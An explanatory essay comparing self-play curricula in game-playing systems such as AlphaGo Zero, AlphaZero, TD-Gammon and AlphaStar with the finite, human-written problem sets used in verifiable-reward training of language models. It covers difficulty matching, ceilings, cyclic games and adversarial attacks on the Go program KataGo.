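# Self-play curricula in games and finite problem supplies in verifiable-reward training

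## Two ways to supply a learner with tasks

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against a current or earlier copy of itself. In verifiable-reward training, a language model attempts problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a second program checks each answer and gives the reward. Researchers usually abbreviate this as RLVR, for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Self-play is much older. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, published in 1995, learned by self-play to compete with human experts at backgammon, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used it to reach a superhuman level, first at Go and then at chess and shogi. Verifiable-reward training came to wide attention with two language models built to reason at length, OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025.

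Both methods use the same learning procedure but get their tasks from different sources. A game-playing program produces new positions whenever it plays, and its opponent gets stronger along with it. In the standard form of verifiable-reward training, a language model draws on a stock of problems that people have written.

Self-play and verifiable-reward training both use reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. The learner's *policy* turns a situation into probabilities over possible actions, such as moves on a board or the next piece of text. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task: a whole game, or a whole written solution. A *reward* is a number that scores the attempt once it ends. An *update* then shifts the parameters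 slightly, so that the actions in well-rewarded rollouts become more probable and those in badly rewarded rollouts less so. The changed policy makes new rollouts, and the cycle repeats for thousands of rounds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the usual methods learn only from rollouts that the current policy produces. A learner that never succeeds at a task therefore has no successful rollouts to reinforce.

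### One game of Go and one contest problem

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from random parameters and used no human games. The same network plays both colours in each training game. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and uses the results to choose the move. When both sides pass, a routine scores the final board by the rules, giving +1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. The network then trains on positions from recent games, and the improved network plays the next games. The first training run produced 4.9 million games in about three days.

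In self-play, every position gives the learner a new task, which is to choose a move. Nobody needs to know the best move, because the rules determine who won and that result is enough to learn from. The learner plays against itself, so the difficulty depends on its own strength. Silver and colleagues show games from three stages of the training run. After three hours, both sides chase captures greedily, as human beginners do. After 70 hours, they fight several battles at once, and white wins by half a point.

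Now the contest problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, print the following one, together with an attempt at it by a partly trained version of their model. Given a number *a* greater than 1, find the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x.

One way to solve it is to write y for √(a + x). Then x² = a − y and y² = a + x, and subtracting the first equation from the second gives (y − x)(y + x) = y + x. Since y + x is positive, y must equal x + 1. Putting that back gives x² + x + 1 − a = 0, whose only positive root is x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. There is one solution, so this is also the sum. (Check: for a = 3 it gives x = 1, and √(3 − √4) is indeed 1.)

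In training, the model gets a question of this kind without the answer and writes 16 separate solutions, each with its final answer in a fixed place. A program compares each final answer with a reference answer on file and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to the required format. Each training step covers 32 questions, or 512 solutions, and the next step takes 32 more questions from the file.

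In verifiable-reward training, the next task comes from a list. DeepSeek's list for mathematics held 26,000 questions from exams and competitions. People wrote the questions and worked out the answers before training began. Each question's author also set its difficulty, anywhere from a regional contest to an international Olympiad, and that difficulty stays the same as the model improves.

The need for a checkable answer narrows the list further. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used only problems whose answers were whole numbers or could be converted to them. When an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model reworded the question to ask for a + b + c. The final list had 17,000 problems.

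Programming problems are a partial exception. The model's program is checked by running it on test cases, and a correct program can pass a good set of tests even if nobody has written it before. But DeepSeek still used human solutions to make tests for several thousand competition problems whose official tests were not public. It had a model generate candidate tests, discarded those that known correct submissions failed, and kept the ones that exposed faulty submissions.

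### Terms and symbols

The *verifier* is the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. It takes a problem x and the model's text y and returns a reward r = V(x, y), which is 1 or 0. Training aims to raise the expected value of r over the whole list of problems. In mathematics the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess after bad reasoning earns the full reward. To see how much this matters, Yue and colleagues read through solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, where guessing should matter most. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, an untuned model reached the right answer to 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had correct reasoning throughout. On AIME, a much harder American competition, the same was true of five out of six problems. Guessing therefore accounted for few of the successes, though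 the samples were small.

The *solve rate* is the share of a model's rollouts on a problem that are correct. For N rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_N, it is r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_N)/N.

The *group-relative advantage* of a rollout, which drives the update, is its reward minus the average reward of all rollouts on the same problem, Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the solve rate is 0.25, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. The update therefore makes the four correct solutions more probable, and does so strongly because success was rare. DeepSeek's version also divides by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards, which gives advantages of roughly +1.7 and −0.6. A *mixed group* is a set of rollouts with at least one success and at least one failure. In any other group, every advantage is zero.

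*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k rollouts on a problem is correct. If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. Averaged over a set of problems, pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves them, while pass@k for large k measures how many it can solve at all.

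A *curriculum* is the sequence of tasks a learner trains on, ordered or selected by difficulty. Somebody has to order a list of contest problems, whereas self-play produces the order automatically. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle and to defend a goal. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, they explain that self-play has this property because, at any level of skill, an opponent of about that level is the right challenge. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call such a self-generated sequence an *autocurriculum*.

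### Number, relative difficulty and ceiling

Writers who contrast the two methods tend to group several advantages of self-play together. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) contrast the unlimited data and ever-improving opponent in *SPIRAL*, a system that trains language models on simple games, with problem sets that people must curate. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) cites the finite supply of checkable problems as the reason for having models generate their own. These claims involve three properties that need to be separated.

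*Number* is how many distinct tasks there are. *Relative difficulty* is how often a given learner succeeds at them at a given stage of its training. A *ceiling* is a level of skill beyond which the learner can't improve by practicing on more of the same tasks. A fixed set of problems can fall short on any one of these and still be adequate on the others.

A set of problems can be well matched to the learner but too small. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) drew 6,922 problems from a much larger pool of open mathematics problems, preserving the pool's spread of difficulty. Only 862 of them gave mixed groups when the model attempted each one eight times. Using the same starting model and recipe, they trained once on all 6,922 problems and once on only the 862, and the smaller set gave better results. This is good evidence that difficulty relative to the learner can matter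 more than the number of problems, but number still matters. At DeepSeek's rate of 32 questions per step, a model would go through 862 problems in 27 steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the company's first model of this type, trained for 10,400 steps.

The opposite case is a set with plenty of problems at the wrong level. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) deliberately built one from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, by keeping 4,300 that the starting model had solved in all eight of its rollouts. That is five times as many problems as the 862, but the model learns almost nothing from them under the ordinary group-relative update.

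A different model might still learn from those same 4,300 problems, because a problem's difficulty also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues took problems that GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did not solve every time, and sorted them into never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. When they swapped one model for another, 32.3% of the problems changed category. With the model held fixed, raising the limit on answer length from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) cut the share of never-solved problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many of those problems had only needed longer answers. Labels such as "Olympiad level" are therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from a set, and a set that suits a model early in training may not suit it later.

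A ceiling is harder to notice, because a set can have one and still be large and well matched to the learner for now. A model that solved about half its attempts across DeepSeek's 26,000 mathematics questions would have plenty to work on, most of it at a useful level. But the hardest questions are Olympiad problems, and once the model solved those reliably, the set would contain nothing harder. Adding another 26,000 questions of the same kind would not raise the ceiling.

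Leibo and colleagues use a one-player version of Go to illustrate how a learner can reach a ceiling even if it can replay a game forever. The player places black stones to surround as much territory as possible, and the best solution is to line the edge of the board. Once the learner has found that solution, there is nothing more to find. Adding a second player with white stones produces real Go, which has occupied people for millennia. Leibo and colleagues call the labour of inventing more and more tasks for a solitary learner "the problem problem".

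An opponent greatly raises the limit on how far a learner can improve, but does not remove it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, mention the common belief that chess, played perfectly by both sides, is a draw. Two perfect players could keep playing new games against an equal opponent, but they would have no mistakes left to correct. This limit is well above human play, as AlphaZero showed by reaching a superhuman level at chess within 24 hours, knowing only the rules.

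### The question

Nothing comparable is known in advance about a list of problems that people wrote and answered. Yue and colleagues describe a widespread hope that verifiable-reward training would take language models beyond their starting abilities, much as reinforcement learning took game-playing programs beyond human champions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) worry that a system more intelligent than people may learn little from tasks set by people. Does the lack of an opponent stop reasoning models from going far beyond the people who write their problems?

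## How an opponent keeps the difficulty matched to the learner

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are the clearest examples of how self-play keeps an opponent at the learner's level. In their training, a neural network guides a search, the search chooses the moves of a game, and the finished game helps train a better network, which then guides the next search.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

The network takes a board position and the moves that led to it, and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and a number between −1 and +1 that predicts which side will win (v). The parameters are random at the start of training, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

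Before each move, the program improves on p by looking ahead. The method is *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program builds a tree whose branches are moves, and each of its 1,600 simulations follows the branches until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. At every fork the simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of v over the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, so it records how well the move has turned out so far. U is a bonus for moves that deserve another look:

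U = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have taken it, "total visits" is the number of simulations through all moves from that position, and c is a constant. A move with a high P and a low N gets a large bonus, which shrinks as N grows. The network evaluates each new position once, and the search includes the result in the average for every move on the path. After the last simulation, the visit counts give a second set of move probabilities, π.

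These search probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than p does. Silver and colleagues measured the difference in the finished program using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The program rated 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without search, and 5,185 with search. The search therefore gives the network a better player to imitate in every position, without humans supplying the moves.

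The program picks its moves from π for both colours until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Each position goes into storage with its π and its z, and training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² pulls the prediction towards the actual result. The term −π · log p pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term keeps the parameters small. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points. The best network then plays the next 25,000 games against itself. Its search starts from better guesses, so the targets improve too.

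AlphaZero works much the same way but drops the 400-game test and always plays with its latest parameters. It also predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess and shogi allow draws.

| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Test match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
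| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016, and AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program. The AlphaZero game counts and the Go result come from the 2017 preprint by Silver and colleagues. The chess and shogi results come from the 2018 journal version by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, the journal version, also reports a longer Go run of 13 days, after which AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

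Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on records of expert human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play version was beating it within 24 hours.

### Why even odds teach the most

No designer set the difficulty of those games. When the same network plays both sides, the sides are equally skilled, so over both colours the learner wins half of the games that aren't drawn. In the first few hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's opponent played like a beginner, which suited a learner that was also a beginner. The opponent became what DeepMind (2017) called "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself" only late in training.

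Even odds are useful because of how much a single result can teach. Suppose that a learner wins with probability p (here a chance of winning, not the network's output), and score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average reward is p. The variance, which measures how much the reward differs from game to game, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, and the learner wins with probability p, the variance of the score is p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the learner always wins or always loses, and it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. The learner's update also depends on this variance. Measured against the average score, a win has an advantage of 1 − p and a loss has −p, so the average size of the advantage is 2p(1 − p), or twice the variance.

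A learner that plays 1,000 games against itself gets about 500 wins with an advantage of +0.5 each and 500 losses with −0.5 each, and the absolute values of these advantages add up to 500. Against a fixed opponent that it has come to beat 99% of the time, it gets 990 wins with an advantage of +0.01 each and 10 losses with −0.99 each, for a total of only 19.8. The same number of games therefore provides about a twenty-fifth of the signal. If the learner updates on groups of 16 games, about 85% of the groups against the fixed opponent contain no losses, so every advantage in them is zero. Against an equal opponent, only about one group in 33,000 is all wins or all losses.

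A fixed opponent is also too strong early on. By the standard Elo formula, a learner wins between 10% and 90% of its games against an opponent only while their ratings are within about 380 points of each other. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144, about 2,000 points below the final AlphaGo Zero. A learner that trained only against AlphaGo Fan would lose almost every game at first, and would win almost every game long before it reached AlphaGo Zero's level. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee illustrates the late stage, when the learner has no defeats to learn from.

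Players can learn from a high-variance result only if it depends on what they do. Two people betting on coin tosses each win half the time, which maximizes the variance, but neither gets any better. The variance, p(1 − p), only limits how much information the result can carry about the players' choices.

AlphaGo Zero does not weight its moves by group-relative advantages. Its network learns to copy the moves chosen by the search, and game results train only the prediction v. But the search relies on v to tell good moves from bad ones. If nearly every stored game were a win for the learner, a network that predicted +1 for all of the learner's positions would make almost no error, yet its predictions would barely help the search choose between moves. When games are close, the network must distinguish winning positions from losing ones to keep its error low.

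### Why new positions keep arising

Matched difficulty would be of little use if the two players kept repeating the same game. Chess and shogi have so many possible positions that repetition is easy to avoid. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, estimates 10⁴⁷ positions for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi. AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would cover fewer than 10¹⁰ positions, even at a generous 200 per game.

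Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, warned that in a game without chance, a program training against itself might explore only a narrow part of even a large space of positions. It could then settle on a very poor strategy that works only because its opponent plays the same way. Backgammon's dice help prevent this because there are 21 possible rolls with about 20 legal moves for each, so each turn can lead to several hundred positions. For other games, Tesauro suggested adding an external source of randomness.

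AlphaGo Zero varies its self-play moves in two ways. For the first 30 moves of a game, it picks each move with probability proportional to its visits in the search, instead of always taking the most visited one. It also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, weighted 75% network and 25% noise. This gives every legal move some chance of being explored, although the search can still reject bad moves. AlphaZero adjusts the noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

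Learning also produces new positions, because a changed network plays different moves and so reaches different parts of the game. Silver and colleagues tracked the corner sequences, called *joseki*, that AlphaGo Zero played most often. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often played an invasion that is common among human professionals, and it later replaced this with a variation of its own. Leibo and colleagues call this kind of search "exploration by exploitation". Each player tries only to win, but because the other player keeps changing, the best available moves keep leading to new positions.

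### From checkers to hide-and-seek

The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that learned to play better checkers than Samuel did after 8 to 10 hours of machine play. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not how much weight each deserved or even whether it was good or bad. Tesauro later cited this work as an example of self-play going wrong for lack of variety.

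The simplest version of TD-Gammon started with random parameters, and its only input was the number of checkers at each point of the backgammon board. The network chose the moves for both sides. After each move, training shifted its prediction for the current position towards its prediction for the next one, or towards the actual result when the game ended. Early games could last for thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed enemy checkers and protect its own, and after tens of thousands it had learned subtler ideas.

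Tesauro could compare self-play with learning from a fixed set of human examples. An earlier program, Neurogammon, had trained on recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. After 200,000 games against itself, the simple version of TD-Gammon was about as good as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and TD-Gammon became far stronger than any earlier program. MIT's *TD-Gammon*, a page of course notes, gives a total of 1.5 million training games. The latest version in 1995 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. TD-Gammon also changed how people play certain opening rolls. Experts had answered them with a risky move called slotting for 30 years, but TD-Gammon chose a different move, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments. Self-play had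 therefore gone beyond the human examples in at least some positions, though the strongest version still relied on features that people had designed.

Two decades later, Bansal and colleagues applied self-play to physical skills. Their simulated wrestlers, which earned their main reward for knocking an opponent down or pushing it out of the ring, learned a stable stance and how to charge and dodge. But when two agents trained together and each always met the other's latest version, one pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Mixing in older versions worked better. When humanoid wrestlers with different training competed, those trained against only the latest opponent won 25% of their games on average, while those trained against random versions from the more recent half of the opponent's history won 63%. For four-legged bodies, drawing on the entire history worked best. Bansal and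 colleagues suggest this is because an untrained four-legged body is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, whereas an untrained humanoid falls over.

Leibo and colleagues explain these results more generally. They define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does compared with the alternatives. When one player finds a good reply to the other's strategy, the value of that strategy falls, and the other player has a new problem to solve. The resulting autocurriculum may cycle through the same strategies instead of producing better ones.

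In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders got +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The only other reward term was a penalty for leaving the play area, so the agents got no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

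At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to use ramps to climb over the shelter walls. Only 10 million games later, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the end, but by 380 million games the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it across the floor to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents move themselves while standing on a box they were holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything. Each of the six strategies made sense only as a reply to what the other side was already doing, so a designer would have had to foresee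 the whole sequence to write it as a list of tasks. Fewer stages appeared when the layout varied less from game to game, and Baker and colleagues thought it unlikely that more than six would appear in the original version.

### What the mechanism needs

Self-play worked in these cases because the games supplied several things that most tasks lack. AlphaGo Zero used the exact rules of Go to list legal moves, work out the resulting positions, and score finished games. If the rules contain errors, the learner can learn to exploit them, as the box-riding seekers did.

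The game's rules must also be enough to determine the winner. The scoring rules people use in Go are not well defined if a game ends before the boundaries between territories are settled, so Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring for training. Wins must also be frequent enough for the players to learn from them. Bansal and colleagues found that untrained agents almost never won by chance, so they rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving forward for the first 10 to 15% of training, then phased this reward out.

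Simulation must be fast enough to supply many games. AlphaZero's chess run averaged about 1,360 finished games per second on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In 1995, Tesauro contrasted the potentially unlimited experience a simulated game provides with financial trading, where a learner may have only a fixed amount of historical data.

The argument for even odds relies on symmetrical roles. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network receives the board from the point of view of whoever is to move, so anything it learns as black also helps it as white. In hide-and-seek, all the agents shared one set of parameters too, but hiding and seeking are different jobs, so learning one may not help with the other. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think that teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Unequal roles can still produce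 a long series of challenges, but the odds may drift away from one half.

A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem when the correct answer is known, and the model can attempt the problem thousands of times with modest compute. However, the problem has no second role for an opponent to fill. Two equal copies of a model could race to solve it, and each would win half of the races that had a winner, but the problem's difficulty would not change.

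## Where opponent-generated difficulty runs out

An equal opponent keeps a game usefully difficult for as long as both players can still improve. In some small games, self-play leads to nearly perfect play. But in other games, a learner can keep beating its latest copy without getting any better, and even superhuman Go programs have weaknesses that self-play did not expose.

### Perfect play

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy is optimal if it secures the best result a player can guarantee against every opponent. In games without chance or hidden information, such as chess, Go and checkers, anyone with enough time could find this result by working backwards from the end. The player to move is winning if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning one. All other positions are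 draws. Every position, including the starting one, therefore has a fixed value.

A self-play curriculum has to end once play is perfect. If AlphaZero's prediction v were right for every position and its search never gave away a win or a draw, each game's result z would equal v. The error (z − v)² would then be zero, and the search would find no better moves than those the network already ranked highest.

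Researchers have found this end point for a few games. *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) proves that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the proof took Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta 18 years of computing on dozens of machines. *Othello is Solved* (2023) shows that Othello is also a draw. Its solution is weak, meaning that it covers best play from the starting position but not from every position a player might reach.

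Chess is unsolved, but most games at the top level already end in draws. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 of their 1,000 games. Suppose two equal players draw at this rate and split the remaining games. If a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, the variance of the score is about 0.04, roughly a sixth of the 0.25 it would be without draws, even though the players are still evenly matched. A high draw rate does not prove that either player is close to perfect, though, because two players with the same blind spot could also draw.

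Some games are small enough to check whether self-play reaches perfect play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the best models were on a par with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly at these sizes. Reaching that level on the largest board took just under three hours on one graphics card. Below that level, strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games.

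Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. For two players with training compute Cᵢ and Cⱼ, each using the best network size for its budget, the expected score of player i is

1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^0.55)

Doubling a player's compute gives it an expected score of about 59% against the original player, and a tenfold increase adds 220 Elo points. The trend ended only as the players approached perfect play. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver.

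In these games, the supply of useful tasks lasted until almost nothing was left to learn, and compute limited progress. Perfect play is far out of reach in larger games. Jones found that the compute it required grew sevenfold each time the Hex board was made one cell wider. If that trend held, perfect play on a 19×19 board would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9×9 board.

### Improvement that goes in circles

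Self-play rewards a learner for beating its current self, but in rock-paper-scissors, doing so is not evidence of overall strength. A learner that always plays rock loses to a new version that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock. After three updates, the learner is back where it started, even though each version beat the one before it. The optimal strategy is to choose each option with probability one third, which breaks even on average against any opponent.

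Such a game is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part, which captures ordinary skill, and a cyclic part. The function φ(v, w) measures how well player v does against player w, with positive values favouring v. In a purely transitive game, each player has a rating f, and φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), so anything that helps against one opponent helps against all of them. In a purely cyclic game, each player's results average zero over all opponents, so gains against some come with losses against others.

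In the disc game, which is cyclic, each player is a point in a disc, and v's payoff against w is φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. On a disc of radius 1, the best reply to a player at (1, 0) is (0, −1). The best reply to that is (−1, 0), then (0, 1), then (1, 0) again. A learner that always trains against its latest version wins clearly at every step but returns to its starting point after four steps. The player at the centre ties with everyone, but it is not the best reply to any of these four players.

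Balduzzi and colleagues address this by training a population of players. Their algorithm keeps the earlier players and finds a Nash equilibrium among them, which here is a mixture of players that at least ties with every member of the population. It then trains each player in the mixture against the opponents it already beats or ties with. The algorithm builds on a player's strengths because training rock to beat paper, for example, would only make it more like scissors.

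One test used Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide 10 coins among three areas and whoever takes the most areas wins. Self-play did worst of the four methods when judged by its final player, but it slightly outperformed two of the other three when judged by all the players it had produced during training. Much of its weakness in this game therefore came from discarding earlier players.

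*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people actually play are structured like a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the variety of styles at that strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, so cycles should fade as players approach perfect play.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy spells out an identity number in stones on half of the board and reads its opponent's number from the other half. It then wins or loses on purpose, according to a table fixed in advance. Nobody plays like this, so the proof doesn't show that a learner would fall into such a cycle.

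For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 programs of varying strength and simulated a learner that repeatedly replaced the oldest member of its population with a program that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies, but above a critical size, nearly all runs reached the strongest programs. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that a learner with a good search starts at a high level of skill, where few cycles remain. This would explain why plain self-play was enough for AlphaZero.

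### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a harder case because players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map, and many strategies have a specific counter. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which replaced the single opponent with a league of opponents.

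AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. Some strategies would have been hard to discover through self-play alone. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps that make an air force effective.

The league had 12 learners and a growing collection of frozen copies of them. DeepMind's goal was to make three *main agents* strong, one for each of the game's races. They played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% were against old opponents they could no longer beat and past *main exploiters*, which trained to defeat the main agents. *League exploiters* trained to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, and DeepMind reset many of them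 to the imitation stage after they joined the league so that they would look for new attacks.

Matchmaking also controlled the difficulty. If x is the learner's chance of beating an opponent, the usual rule weighted that opponent by a power of (1 − x), so the learner played no games against opponents it always beat. For struggling learners, the weight was x(1 − x), the variance of the result, which is highest for evenly matched opponents.

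After 44 days of league training with almost 900 agents, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players, up from 84% after imitation alone. In smaller comparisons, plain self-play produced agents with a high rating but more forgetting, as measured by their lowest win rate against their own past versions. The ranking came from anonymous online games, so people had little chance to study AlphaStar and repeat a winning trick. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it is.

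A league also depends on how well its exploiters find weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league, with one main agent and four exploiters, that kept improving but had little strategic variety. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that giving exploiters specific goals made them much better at finding weaknesses.

### Losing to a weak player

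*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) shows that a superhuman Go program can lose to a player that amateurs can beat, which should not happen if cycles fade near the top. The program was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it, starting from random parameters. The adversary first faced early versions of KataGo without search, then stronger versions, and finally the strongest network with more and more search.

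The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo running without search by getting it to pass too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

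Human amateurs beat both adversaries. A coauthor who is a Go expert learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 simulations per move, but further training of the adversary made the attack work again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

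The first three rows below come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
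| After nine rounds of defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | new ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of defence | new ring attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The new attacker almost always lost to the nine-round program once that program searched more deeply. But every defended program still lost often to at least one attacker, and the last attacker in the nine-round series was trained with only 26% as much compute as its victim.

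Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Both sides in self-play have the same blind spots. If neither copy of KataGo detects that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, and no game result corrects the mistake. This can explain how the weakness arose, but not why it lasted after the defended programs had trained on many ring positions. They still failed when the ring's size or contents changed, a difference that people handle easily, so part of the problem is how the networks generalise.

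Rare positions may be a weak point of self-play more generally. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often AlphaZero-style players reached each position. A few positions were very common and most were rare. In Connect Four, predictions became less accurate as positions became rarer, even though the rare ones were easier for a conventional solver.

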